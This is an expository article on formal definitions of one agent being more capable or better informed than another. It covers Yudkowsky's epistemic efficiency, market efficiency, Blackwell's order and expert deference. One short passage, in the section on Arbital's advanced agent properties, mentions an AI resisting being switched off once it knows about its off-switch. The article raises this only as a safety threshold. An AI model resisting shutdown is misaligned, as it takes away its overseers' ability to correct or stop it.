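# Formal criteria for when one agent counts as more capable than another

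## What has to be settled before one agent can be called more capable than another?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an *agent* is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person or a chess program. People often rank agents, saying that one doctor diagnoses better than another, that a program plays chess above any human level, or that a future machine might be "smarter than us". What would make such a claim true is less obvious, and several researchers have tried to state an exact criterion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI safety, proposed one called *efficiency* in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry on Arbital, a reference website about mathematics and AI. Roughly, an agent surpasses you in some field if you can neither predict whether its estimates will be too high or too low nor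 think of a better way to achieve its goals. Other researchers have proposed numerical scores of intelligence, or rules for ranking two agents directly.

### Agents, goals and errors

A program's *environment* is whatever it acts on and receives observations and rewards from. For a chess program, this is the board, the rules and the opponent. Its *policy* is the rule that gives its action for every history of observations. A complete policy for White would list a reply to every sequence of moves Black could play. Nobody could write out that list, but a program is equivalent to one because it returns a move for any history.

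*Utility* is a number for how much the agent prefers an outcome. Say a win is worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. A player seldom knows how a move will turn out, so she has to weigh each outcome by its probability. The *expected utility* of an action $a$ is

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o),$$

where $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent takes action $a$. Suppose a quiet move gives a 30% chance of winning, 60% of drawing and 10% of losing. Its expected utility is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.60. A risky sacrifice with chances of 50%, 10% and 40% comes to 0.55, so the quiet move is better. Now suppose it is the last round of a tournament and a draw is worth only 0.1 to this player. The quiet move drops to 0.36 and the sacrifice to 0.51. She still prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss, exactly as before, and yet the right move has changed. For this reason Yudkowsky, in *Standard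 agent properties*, requires an agent's preferences to be quantitative and not merely ordered. Otherwise they can't combine with probabilities.

He adds that *bounded* agents, those with limited computing power, cannot evaluate every possible action, and so cannot maximise expected utility except in very simple cases. Since every real agent is bounded, any useful criterion for "more capable" has to compare agents that all fall short of maximising expected utility.

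An *estimate* is the value an agent gives for something it doesn't know exactly, such as the chance of winning from a certain position. *Bias* is the average error over many estimates, and *random error* is the scatter around that average. Take two invented programs. Program P always puts the chance of winning 5 percentage points too high. Program Q is 10 points too high half the time and 10 points too low the other half, with no pattern that anyone can find. A standard measure of inaccuracy, the mean squared error, is the square of the bias plus the variance of the scatter:

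$$\text{P: } 5^2 + 0 = 25, \qquad \text{Q: } 0^2 + 100 = 100.$$

By this measure P is much more accurate than Q. But anyone who has noticed that P guesses too high can beat it by subtracting 5, whereas nobody can improve on Q without knowing which way it will miss this time. P makes a *predictable error*, one whose direction an observer can foresee, but the direction of Q's errors is clear only afterward. So even in this toy case, a criterion based on accuracy ranks P above Q, while one based on predictable error ranks Q above P.

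### What "A is more capable than B" leaves out

The claim that one agent is more capable than another is incomplete until someone specifies the domain, whose goals count, how much time and computing power each agent has, and who judges.

The *domain* is the range of questions or tasks within which the comparison holds. *AI risk, new executive summary* points out that nobody would now pit the best human mind against a cheap pocket calculator at long division. Yet nobody concludes that the calculator is the better mathematician. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives a harder case. A bee can make a hive and a beaver can make a dam, but neither can look at the other's work and build a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure. We can't say which is the more capable builder until we specify hives or dams.

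The boundaries of a domain must also be defined carefully. A careful person can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no machine, however powerful, can outplay her at it. Arbital makes an exception for the real-world problem of playing tic-tac-toe against a human, who can be bribed or distracted. Whether a machine could surpass a careful player therefore depends on whether the domain includes actions such as bribery or only the moves of the game.

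Goals matter because the same action can be excellent for one purpose and terrible for another. The tournament player who sacrifices a piece looks reckless to a spectator who values draws at half a point, and by her own valuation she chose correctly. Yudkowsky's efficiency uses the agent's own preferences. The reasoning behind that choice appears in *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, which takes up a thesis of the philosopher Nick Bostrom: more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, a dislike of what an agent is after tells you nothing about how good it is at getting it. (The same work finds that "intelligence" has too many connotations and suggests "efficiency" as a better word.)

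An agent's goals have to be specified before anyone observes its actions. If the observer may assign goals afterward, he can count any blunder as a success. For example, he could say that a chess player who left her queen to be captured wanted to lose it.

Changing the time or computing power available can reverse a ranking. Suppose one chess program, the *search program*, examines every line of play up to some depth, at a million positions a second. A typical position has about thirty legal moves, so looking $n$ half-moves ahead (a half-move is one turn by one side) means examining roughly $30^n$ positions. In one second the program can examine $30^4$ (810,000) positions, so it looks four half-moves ahead. In an hour it can examine 3.6 billion, which covers $30^6$ (729 million) but not $30^7$, so it looks six ahead. A second program, the *glance program*, doesn't search. It plays at once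 from a trained judgement of positions and gains nothing from extra time. Suppose it plays exactly as well as the search program does at five half-moves. The glance program is then the stronger player when each move is limited to one second, but the weaker when the limit is an hour.

The glance program is the stronger player at one second per move, but the search program is stronger at one hour. They are level at about 24 seconds, the time it takes to examine $30^5$ positions. Faster hardware has the same effect as more time. On a computer 900 times faster, the search program reaches six half-moves within a second and comes out ahead under the same time limit. (Real chess programs skip most lines of play, so they search much deeper, but the same pattern holds.) Which program is better depends on the conditions of the comparison, because each time limit gives the search program a different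 policy, and the glance program beats one of these policies and loses to another. Equal time is also not the only fair rule. A comparison could equalise electricity or cost instead, and might rank the programs differently.

One must also specify the *observer*, the person, group or program relative to which one judges the agent. In Arbital's chess example, an ordinary person will find no mistake in a modern chess program's play that she can understand as a mistake, though the entry makes an exception for an International Grandmaster with hours to think. Tools change the observer too. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* claims that people can no longer detect a systematic departure from winning play "without machine assistance". For this purpose, a spectator with a stronger program on her phone is a different observer from the same spectator without it.

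Judging involves both serving as the standard that the agent has to beat and establishing what happened, and the two are easily confused. In chess, the rules establish what happened, so a beginner can see which of two programs delivered checkmate even if every earlier move baffled her. No such rules exist for comparing two rival plans for a national economy, and an observer who can't improve on either plan may also be unable to tell which one worked.

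### Better than anyone, or better than everyone?

The best-known definitions of a machine far above human level fill some of these gaps and leave others open. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition covers all intellectual activities and compares the machine with one person at a time. Good did not mention time limits or whose goals count.

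I. J. Good used the definition to argue that an ultraintelligent machine would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design still better ones. The argument needs a little more than the definition supplies, because teams design machines, and a machine that outdoes every individual engineer might still not outdo five hundred of them working together. People would plausibly run many copies of the machine, but then the agent being compared is the group of copies.

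Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that thinks far better than "humans in virtually all domains of interest". On its own, "humans" could mean the best individual or the whole species. The individual reading fits his earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which compares superintelligence with "the best human brains". It also fits the book, which uses a separate term, *strong superintelligence*, for an intellect vastly above the combined intellectual resources of contemporary humanity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* likewise uses "the smartest human being on Earth" as its yardstick.

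Yudkowsky's standard of comparison is humanity as a whole. On Arbital, "efficient" with no qualification means efficient relative to all of humanity across all domains, and humanity here presumably includes its computers. Arbital's one-line definition of a superintelligence requires performance strictly higher than that of "any and all humans" on every cognitive problem. Taken literally, this definition excludes every possible agent, because none can be strictly better than a perfect human player of tic-tac-toe. A fuller wording in Arbital's list of advanced agent properties avoids this problem by accepting performance that is strongly superhuman "or else at least optimal". Bostrom's "virtually all domains of interest" also avoids it, but someone must decide which domains are of interest.

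### Where efficiency comes from

The entry on efficiency is one of a selection of old Arbital entries introduced on LessWrong in *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, which dates the writing to about 2015–2017 and names Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Paul Christiano among the writers. Arbital's index *By Editor* credits the efficiency entry to Yudkowsky. Dates on neighbouring entries fit that range. For example, Yudkowsky's *AI alignment* (2015), the main entry on how to build AI systems whose operation has good outcomes, dates from March 2015, and he updated it in January 2017.

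Different safety problems appear at different levels of ability, so Yudkowsky listed "advanced agent properties" to identify which ability leads to which problem. *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives the example of an off-switch. An AI's resistance to being switched off becomes a concern only once the AI knows that it has an off-switch and that pressing it would keep the AI from its other goals. The list includes this knowledge because it is the threshold at which the problem appears.

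Arbital deliberately gives no necessary and sufficient conditions for "advanced". Its suggested reply to a philosophy student who proves that no machine could be truly intelligent is that the label makes no difference if the machine is building a Dyson sphere (a structure around a star that captures its energy). Some of the thresholds it lists are absolute, such as choosing actions by their expected consequences. Others, such as efficiency, are relative to human ability. According to the entry, being efficient relative to human civilisation is sufficient, but not necessary, for an AI to be able to use any tactic that a human can think of and anticipate any tactic that a human has thought of.

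Yudkowsky built the notion to forecast what a powerful system would do without any account of how it works inside, not as a theory of what intelligence is. That helps explain why the definition refers to "you" and doesn't measure how far ahead the agent is. According to LessWrong's gloss on the entry, the appeal is that never making a mistake you could predict is more specific than the vague "smarter than you".

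Efficiency has an epistemic and an instrumental part because writers on LessWrong divide rationality the same way. *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* distinguishes *epistemic* rationality, which is about the accuracy of beliefs, from *instrumental* rationality, which is about achieving one's values. Epistemic efficiency therefore concerns an agent's estimates, and instrumental efficiency concerns its choices.

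### Three kinds of criterion

Efficiency is a criterion *relative to an observer* because it depends on whether a particular person or group could improve on the agent. Formal accounts of *deference*, which means adopting another agent's estimate or choice as one's own on learning what it is, are also relative to an observer. The same agent can meet such a criterion for one observer and fail it for another, and meeting it does not show how large the gap between agent and observer is.

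A criterion *by score* gives each agent a number, so any two agents can be compared, including the bee and the beaver. The usual starting point is AI researcher Shane Legg's definition, which MIRI adopts, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". But someone has to decide how much hives count relative to dams, and a different weighting can change which agent scores higher.

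*Direct comparison* puts two agents in the same environments and compares their results in each one. In its strictest form, one agent ranks above another only through *dominance*, meaning it does at least as well in every environment considered and better in at least one. This method requires no weights, and the observer only needs to be able to read the results. But it can't rank the bee and the beaver, or any other two agents that each outperform the other in some environment.

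## When are an agent's estimates free of errors that you can predict?

An agent is *epistemically efficient* relative to you, within a domain, if you cannot predict whether its estimates will be too high or too low. Yudkowsky's example, in Arbital's entry on efficiency, is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence may not know the exact number, but you shouldn't expect it to guess 10% too high, because it could follow whatever reasoning led you to expect the overestimate and lower its guess.

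In symbols, let $X$ be the unknown quantity, $a$ the agent's estimate of it, and $I$ everything you know. The agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if

$$E[X \mid a, I] = a,$$

where $E$ is an expected value, an average weighted by your own probabilities. In words, once you learn the agent's estimate and combine it with everything else you know, you arrive at the same estimate yourself. If the agent's estimate is 100 and you still expect 95, you are predicting that it is 5 too high.

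For an agent's estimates to be free of predictable errors, the errors must average zero for each estimate the agent might give, not just overall. Suppose a program that predicts exam marks is 10 points too high whenever it predicts a mark above 50, and 10 points too low whenever it predicts one below 50. If both cases are equally common, its errors average zero overall. But anyone who sees a prediction of 70 can correct it to 60.

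### How an efficient agent can often be wrong

Take a program that forecasts the number of visitors to a museum each day. Whatever figure it gives, attendance turns out on average 10 lower, and the errors scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 30. Its mean squared error is

$$10^2 + 30^2 = 1000.$$

Anyone who can predict the bias can subtract 10 from every forecast, which cuts the mean squared error to 900. Suppose the programmers remove the bias themselves. If the remaining errors follow a bell curve, the program still misses by more than 30 visitors about one day in three, but it is efficient relative to anyone who can't predict whether a forecast will be too high or too low.

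Random error can still leave you something to correct. Suppose a faulty counter at the museum door is as likely to read too high as too low on any day, again with a standard deviation of 30. You also know that attendance averages 300 with a standard deviation of 40. One evening the counter reads 390. It was probably a busy day, but the counter probably also erred upward, because days with 390 visitors are rare. If both attendance and the counter's errors follow bell curves, your best estimate keeps only a fraction of the reading's distance from 300:

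$$300 + \frac{40^2}{40^2 + 30^2}\,(390 - 300) \approx 358.$$

So you predict that the reading is about 32 too high. Statisticians would call the counter unbiased, since its errors average zero for any true attendance. But it isn't efficient relative to you, because an efficient agent would already have corrected for the error you predict.

Some errors are unavoidable for any agent. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers a ball bouncing between three round disks, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from the others. Two paths that start slightly apart meet the curved edge at different angles, so they separate further on the way to the next disk. Each bounce multiplies the gap by at least 5. An initial uncertainty the width of an atom, $10^{-10}$ m, therefore grows to at least $5^{12} \times 10^{-10}$ m, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than a disk's radius, so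 nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk. A superintelligence that had to predict the ball's position after 15 bounces would usually be wrong, but you could not predict the direction of its error.

### What the condition guarantees

Efficiency implies that you should expect the agent to be at least as accurate as you are. To see why, let $g$ be your own estimate, worked out from $I$. Your error is the agent's error plus the difference between the two estimates:

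$$X - g = (X - a) + (a - g).$$

Squaring both sides gives

$$(X-g)^2 = (X-a)^2 + (a-g)^2 + 2(X-a)(a-g).$$

Once you know $a$ and $I$, the difference $a - g$ is a fixed number, and the efficiency condition makes the expected value of $X - a$ zero. The last term therefore has an expected value of zero whatever $a$ turns out to be. What remains is

$$E[(X-g)^2] = E[(X-a)^2] + E[(a-g)^2].$$

The final term can't be negative, so you can't expect to beat the agent, and it equals the amount by which you should expect your mean squared error to exceed the agent's. If the museum program's mean squared error is 900 and your forecasts typically differ from the program's by 40 visitors, you should expect a mean squared error of 900 + 40² = 2500. Your typical miss is then 50 visitors, compared with 30 for the program.

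Nothing in this derivation changes if you see $a$ first and use it to form $g$, for example by subtracting 10 from it or by averaging it with your own guess. So no adjustment of the agent's estimate helps either. The reverse also holds. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is always the expected value given what you know, so if you can find no adjustment that lowers the expected squared error, then $E[X \mid a, I]$ must equal $a$. (*Total trust*, a weaker condition from the philosophy of deference, requires only that on learning that the agent's estimate is at least some number, you expect at least that number too.)

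All these expected values are based on your probabilities, which may be wrong. A person with false beliefs about museums may see a bias in the program that isn't there, or miss one that is. Yudkowsky writes about errors you can "systematically predict", which seems to require that your predictions come true, not just that you believe them. We can capture that reading by replacing your probabilities with the actual frequencies over many cases. The algebra stays the same, and the conclusion becomes that the agent *is* at least as accurate as you, not just that you expect it to be.

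### Why greater accuracy is not enough

The converse is false, because an agent can be more accurate than you and still make errors whose direction you can predict. Suppose you and an agent each estimate the weight of a parcel. The agent's errors have a standard deviation of 1 kg, and yours have a standard deviation of 2 kg. The errors are independent, and you initially considered every weight equally likely (a *flat prior*), so the two estimates are your only information about the weight.

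The best way to combine independent estimates is to weight each by one over its variance. Here that means 1 for the agent and 1/4 for you, or 0.8 and 0.2 once the weights add up to one. The combined estimate has a mean squared error of

$$0.8^2 \times 1 + 0.2^2 \times 4 = 0.8,$$

compared with 1 for the agent alone and 4 for you alone. If the agent's estimate is 20 kg and yours is 25 kg, you should settle on 21 kg. You are therefore predicting that the agent is 1 kg too low, although it is much the better judge of parcels.

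Your estimate becomes useless once the agent has taken account of everything you know. Your error is then the agent's error plus some further error of your own. If the agent's error has variance 1 and your further error has variance 3, your total error has variance 4. The gap between your estimate and the agent's reflects only your further error. Efficiency therefore depends on what information the agent has used as well as on how accurate it is. Yudkowsky also concludes that an efficient agent must be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that people use. If the truth sometimes lay among hypotheses that you could consider and the agent couldn't, you would sometimes predict better than it did.

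A reader's comment below Arbital's entry offers a short proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at every task, but one of its premises is too weak. The comment assumes that the superintelligence corrects any bias it knows about, and that it is better than people at predicting its own remaining errors. If people could predict one of those errors, the comment argues, so could the superintelligence, and it would already have corrected it. But in the parcel example, the agent was better than you at estimating weights, and you could still improve on its estimates. The proof has to assume that the superintelligence can predict *every* error that people can.

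The hydrogen argument has a similar limit because it covers reasoning, not private facts. If you have just put seven coins in your pocket, an agent that didn't see you do it may well guess four, and you would know that its guess is too low. Yudkowsky's claim is much more plausible for stars, because you have no evidence about them that a superintelligence would lack.

### The efficient market hypothesis

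Yudkowsky's main precedent for an epistemically efficient agent is a stock market. The *efficient market hypothesis* holds that prices always "fully reflect" the available information, as the economist Eugene Fama put it. Cochrane and Moskowitz, in *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance*, attribute this to competition. Traders who learn that an asset will be worth more than it costs today try to buy it, and their buying pushes up the price until it reflects the news.

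Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, admits that "fully reflect" is too general to test and makes it exact by using expected returns. Let $p_t$ be today's price, $p_{t+1}$ the price a year from now (including any dividends), $\Phi_t$ the information in question, and $r$ the return that investors require for holding the share. The market is efficient with respect to $\Phi_t$ if

$$E[p_{t+1} \mid \Phi_t] = (1 + r)\,p_t.$$

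This is the condition for epistemic efficiency, with $(1+r)\,p_t$ as the agent's estimate and $\Phi_t$ as what the observer knows. If a share costs 100 and investors require a 6% return, the estimate for next year's price is 106. The expected rise is part of the estimate, so it is not a predictable error. Risk-averse investors need the prospect of a gain to compensate them for bearing risk, as an Econlib encyclopedia entry explains.

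Economists test the hypothesis against three bodies of information, which correspond to three observers. Weak-form tests check whether someone who knows only past prices could predict returns. Semi-strong tests add public information such as annual earnings, and strong-form tests check whether anyone has private information that prices don't reflect. In 1970 Fama found no important evidence against the first two forms and only limited evidence against the third. The economist Burton Malkiel defines a market as efficient with respect to some information if revealing it to everyone would leave prices unchanged (reproduced in lecture slides by Franzoni, 2026). In the parcel example, the agent that estimated 20 kg fails the corresponding test, because it should move to 21 kg when it hears your estimate.

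The economist Michael Jensen wrote in 1978 that he believed there was "no other proposition in economics which has more solid empirical evidence supporting it" than the efficient market hypothesis. *The Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2000), a survey from the Reserve Bank of Australia, quotes him and says that the next twenty years of research and market experience undermined this confidence.

One theoretical objection, which Grossman and Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), is that prices can't reflect all information if information costs money. In their model, each trader can pay a cost $c$ to learn something about an asset's future return, or pay nothing and infer what he can from the price. Suppose the price revealed everything that the paying traders knew. Each of them would then do just as well without paying, so they would all stop. But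 the price would then reveal nothing, and someone would gain by paying again, so neither situation can last.

Grossman and Stiglitz escape the paradox by adding noise. Random changes in the supply of the asset also move its price, so a trader who sees only a high price can't tell good news from a shortage of shares. Informed traders keep an advantage, and people go on buying information until that advantage just covers the cost. When some traders are informed and others aren't, the fraction of the purchasable information that is missing from the price is

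$$1 - \rho^2 = \frac{e^{2\alpha c} - 1}{n}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the price and the purchasable information, $\alpha$ is the traders' aversion to risk, and $n$ is the variance of the part of the return that traders can pay to learn divided by the variance of the part that nobody can learn. With $\alpha c = 0.05$ and $n = 1$, about 10.5% of the information is missing from the price. Doubling the cost $c$ raises this to 22%. The amount of noise makes no difference, because noise makes the price less informative but also attracts more informed traders, and the two effects cancel exactly.

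Leaving aside the reward for risk, a trader who has paid for information can predict which way the price is wrong, while a trader who sees only the price can't, so the market is efficient relative only to the second trader. The paradox doesn't carry over to a single agent that gathers information for its own decisions, because it doesn't give away the benefit through a public price. But such an agent still has reason to stop investigating when more evidence would take more resources to gather than it was worth, and an observer who already had that evidence could then predict some of the agent's errors.

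In his second *Efficient Capital Markets* paper, Fama (1991) accepts that the strict hypothesis is "surely false", since information and trading have costs. He finds a version he credits to Jensen more sensible: prices reflect information up to the point where acting on more of it would cost more than it earned. Fama considers the *joint-hypothesis problem* more serious. You can't infer the market's estimate from a price without a theory of the return that investors require. Suppose shares that cost 100 go on to average 108, and your theory puts the required return at 6%. Either the market underestimated the shares or investors really required 8%, and you can't tell which from the prices alone. Fama concludes that precise inferences about how efficient markets are will probably remain impossible. A weather service's temperature forecasts are easier to judge, because you can compare them directly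 with the thermometer.

### How far prices meet the condition

Yudkowsky relies on a much weaker claim than the textbook hypothesis, namely that nobody can reliably predict 10% changes over one month in the share prices of S&P 500 companies (about 500 large American firms). He extends this confidence to prices in heavily traded markets, but not to the decisions of the companies traded there. His claim is compatible with prices falling sharply, and with the market being wrong in that sense, as long as nobody can reliably predict the fall.

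A run of profits does not refute the claim either. Arbital gives the example of selling options, where the seller collects small payments and occasionally suffers a huge loss. Suppose that each month a seller has a 99% chance of earning $1 and a 1% chance of losing $99. The strategy earns nothing on average, yet about 60% of sellers would have no loss in their first 50 months and might well believe they had found an error in the market.

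There is good evidence that the share prices of large companies contain little predictable error over short periods. Fama (1991) reports a study of the New York Stock Exchange from 1962 to 1985 in which the correlation between one week's return and the next was only 0.09 for the largest tenth of stocks, so last week's return accounted for less than 1% of the variation in this week's. For portfolios containing the smallest 40% of stocks, the correlation was around 0.3, which accounts for about 9% of the variation, though infrequent trading in small stocks explains part of this correlation.

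Share prices that are hard to predict over a month may still be far from what the shares are worth. The economists Robert Shiller and Lawrence Summers described markets in which prices drift away from underlying value and return very slowly. Suppose a share is 20% overpriced and the gap closes by 2% of itself each month. The predictable fall in the first month is 0.4 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary price movements. Over three years the predictable fall is about 10 points, but tests on weekly or monthly returns would miss nearly all of it.

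Long-run tests can't settle whether real markets behave this way. Fama cites estimates that as much as 40% of the variance of returns over two to ten years is predictable, compared with a small part of the variance over days or months. But sixty years of data contain few separate five-year periods. When Fama and Kenneth French dropped 1926–1940 from one such test, the strong evidence of reversals over three to five years disappeared. Even a solid result wouldn't prove that prices were wrong, because investors may rationally require higher returns at some times than at others (the joint-hypothesis problem). *The Efficient Market Hypothesis* nevertheless lists periods when prices appeared significantly misaligned for a long time, though it also finds it approximately true that fund managers can't systematically outperform the market. Both can be true, since a person can believe that prices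 are too high without knowing when they will fall.

Researchers have also found many *anomalies*, characteristics of companies that seem to predict which shares will do better. To separate real patterns from flukes, McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tested 97 predictors from 80 published studies. For each predictor, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares it favoured and betting against the fifth it disfavoured. They then compared the returns in three periods: the years covered by the original study, the years between the end of its data and publication, and the years after publication.

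| Period | Average monthly return |
|---|---|
| Original study's data | 0.582% |
| After the data ended, before publication | 0.402% |
| After publication | 0.264% |

If a pattern in stock returns is a pure fluke, it should vanish as soon as the original data end. If it is a reward for risk, it should persist after publication, because investors who learn of it have no reason to trade differently. If it comes from an error in prices, it should shrink after publication as traders learn of it and exploit it. McLean and Pontiff estimated that, compared with the original data, returns were 26% lower between the end of those data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. They attribute at most 26 points of the decline to flukes and at least the other 32 to traders who had learned of the pattern. Returns also held up better where shares were costly or risky to trade. This is fairly strong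 evidence that prices had contained errors that an informed observer could predict, but weaker evidence that they still do, because the remaining returns could be a reward for risk or come from an error too expensive to exploit.

Even in the original data, the average predictor earned about 0.6% a month, far less than the 10% that Yudkowsky says nobody can foresee. His narrow claim is therefore easily consistent with the research on anomalies, but the exact equation $E[X \mid a, I] = a$ probably is not. Anyone who calls a real market efficient is allowing for some predictable error, and whether an error of half a percent matters depends on what the observer would do with it.

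Fama's later defence of the efficient market hypothesis shows why an agent's errors must average zero for each estimate and not just overall. Fama observes that apparent overreaction to news is about as common as underreaction, as one would expect if anomalies were due to chance. This supports the hypothesis only if nobody can predict which will occur. If one kind of news regularly led to overreaction and another to underreaction, the errors would cancel out overall, as they did for the program that predicted exam marks, but an observer could still correct them case by case.

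Markets also differ from most agents in how they lose their biases. Timmermann and Granger (2002), in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting*, point out that forecasters change prices when they trade on a pattern, so the pattern disappears once enough investors discover it. Subtracting 10 from the museum program's forecasts doesn't change the program, so its next forecast will also be 10 too high unless it learns from its own record or somebody corrects it.

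## How can it be stated mathematically that another agent is better informed?

Epistemic efficiency concerns one observer and one estimate at a time, but calling an agent better informed usually means that it knows more about a range of questions. Statisticians, philosophers and AI researchers have each made that broader claim precise. Some of their accounts compare the agent's opinions with another source's signals, some with your own opinions before you hear the agent's, and some with your own opinions afterwards.

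### Blackwell's order

In statistics, an *experiment* is anything that produces a signal whose probabilities depend on some unknown fact. Blood tests and weather forecasters are both experiments in this sense. In *Comparison of Experiments*, David Blackwell (1951) ranked one experiment as at least as informative as another if every decision-maker can expect to do at least as well with it, whatever she believed beforehand and whatever she stands to gain or lose.

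Nobody could check every decision-maker one by one, but Blackwell's theorem makes that unnecessary. Experiment $A$ is at least as informative as experiment $B$ exactly when $B$ is a *garbled* copy of $A$, which means that someone who saw only $A$'s signal could imitate $B$ by adding noise. In symbols,

$$P_B(t \mid \theta) = \sum_s G(t \mid s)\,P_A(s \mid \theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is the unknown fact, $s$ is a signal from $A$, $t$ is a signal from $B$, and $G(t \mid s)$ is the chance of reporting $t$ after seeing $s$. The noise can't depend on $\theta$, because the person adding it doesn't know $\theta$.

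Suppose a sharp test for a disease comes out positive for 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people, and a blunt test for 70% and 30%. If a doctor reverses the sharp test's result at random a quarter of the time, sick people test positive with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and healthy people with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3. These are the blunt test's figures, so if the tests cost the same, no doctor has a reason to prefer the blunt one.

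Half of the theorem is easy to prove. Anyone who has the sharp test can reverse a quarter of its results and then do whatever she would have done with the blunt test, so she can't be worse off. The hard part is proving that whenever $B$ is not a garbled copy of $A$, $B$ is better for some decision. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof of the equivalence and extended it to experiments with infinitely many outcomes. Statisticians also call the theorem the Blackwell–Sherman–Stein theorem, and *On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) gives a streamlined proof.

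The order leaves many pairs of experiments unranked. For example, a no-miss test might be positive for every sick person but also for 40% of healthy people, while a no-false-alarm test is never positive for a healthy person but misses 40% of the sick. A blood bank, half of whose samples are infected, loses 100 if it uses infected blood and 1 if it throws away clean blood. With the no-miss test, it can discard the positive samples and lose an average of 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 per sample. With the no-false-alarm test, it does best to ignore the result and discard everything, losing 0.5. A surgeon, half of whose patients are sick, loses 100 if she operates on a healthy patient and 1 if she leaves a sick one untreated. She should choose the no-false-alarm test, because her average loss is 0.2 with that test and 0.5 with the no-miss test.

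*Notes on Blackwell Dominance* compares experiments by the *risk vectors* they make achievable. A risk vector lists a decision rule's expected loss in each possible state of the world. With the no-miss test, a doctor can catch every sick person while raising a false alarm for 40% of healthy people. With the no-false-alarm test, she can catch every sick person only by treating everyone as sick, which raises a false alarm for every healthy person. Each test makes some risk vectors achievable that the other doesn't.

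Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg, in *The Comparison and Evaluation of Forecasters* (1983), applied the order to people. They treated a forecaster as an experiment whose signal is the probability she announces. A forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on 70% of the days when she says 70%, and likewise for every other probability she announces. Someone who announces the average frequency of rain every day is calibrated but tells you nothing about tomorrow in particular, so DeGroot and Fienberg ranked calibrated forecasters by *refinement*. Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if B's forecasts are a garbled copy of A's.

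In a place where it rains on half of all days, a calibrated forecaster who always says 90% or 10% corresponds to the sharp test, and a calibrated one who always says 70% or 30% corresponds to the blunt test. Their mean squared errors are 0.09 and 0.21, compared with 0.25 for someone who says 50% every day.

A *proper scoring rule* is a penalty that a forecaster minimises, on average, by announcing her real opinion. Squared error is one example. DeGroot and Fienberg proved that a more refined forecaster does at least as well under every such rule. The converse holds too. Pruss (2025) derives it from a correspondence between proper scoring rules and convex functions, which are functions whose average can only rise as opinions spread out towards certainty. One experiment is at least as good as another exactly when the opinions it would leave you with have at least as high an average under every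 convex function. (QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* draws on a Bayesian interpretation by Kihlstrom from 1984.)

The order ranks one test above another only when the first scores at least as well under every proper scoring rule. If half of all patients are sick, the no-miss test leaves you 71% confident that a patient is sick after a positive result and 0% after a negative one. The no-false-alarm test leaves you at 100% after a positive result and 29% after a negative one. The mean squared error is about 0.14 for both tests, but some other proper scoring rules give the first test a better score, and some give the second a better score.

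Blackwell's order measures what an ideal reasoner could learn from a signal, not how accurate the agent's own opinions are. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain before every wet day and 90% before every dry day ranks at the top, because anyone who knows her habit can reverse her forecasts. The order also doesn't account for how much computation it takes to use a signal. The product of two 300-digit primes determines the primes, so the product and the pair of primes count as equally informative, although nobody can recover the primes from the product in a reasonable time on an existing computer.

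### Deferring to an expert who has doubts

Philosophers usually begin with the agent's stated opinions. In *Belief and the Will* (1984), Bas van Fraassen proposed the *reflection principle* for your own future opinions. On the supposition that tomorrow you will be 70% sure of something, you should be 70% sure of it now. Haim Gaifman's *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities* (1988) generalises this to other people and things. A probability function is an *expert* for you if, for any claim, you would adopt its probability on learning it. *Deference Done Right* lists candidates for such deference, including highly rational agents, objective chances and your own future credences.

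Write $\pi$ for your present probabilities and $P$ for the expert's, whatever they turn out to be. Reflection requires

$$\pi(\,\cdot \mid P = \rho) = \rho$$

for every set of opinions $\rho$ that the expert might have. Since $\pi$ already includes everything you know, this is the condition for epistemic efficiency applied to every quantity at once.

Reflection fails for a *modest* expert, one who isn't certain that hers are the expert opinions. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proves this. For example, suppose that either Ann or Ben is the expert. Ann is 70% sure that she is, and Ben is 60% sure that he is. If you suppose that Ann is the expert, reflection requires you to adopt her opinions, including her 70% confidence that she is the expert. But given that supposition, the probability that she is the expert is 100%. Gaifman's principle leads to the same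 contradiction, so neither principle lets you defer to anyone who might have such doubts.

A popular repair, *new reflection*, is to adopt the opinions the expert would have if she were told that she was the expert. This removes the contradiction but still allows absurd cases. Suppose there are two candidates, and whichever one is the expert is only 20% sure that she is. Once told, she would be certain and correct about who the expert is, so new reflection holds. Until then, she is 80% confident in the wrong candidate, so you would do better to toss a coin.

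Dorst and colleagues suggest that you defer to an expert when you would rather let her decide for you than decide by your present opinions, whatever the decision. She uses her own probabilities but your utilities. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition on estimates, which they call *total trust*. Let $E(X)$ be the expert's estimate of a quantity $X$. You totally trust her if

$$E_\pi[X \mid E(X) \ge t\,] \ge t$$

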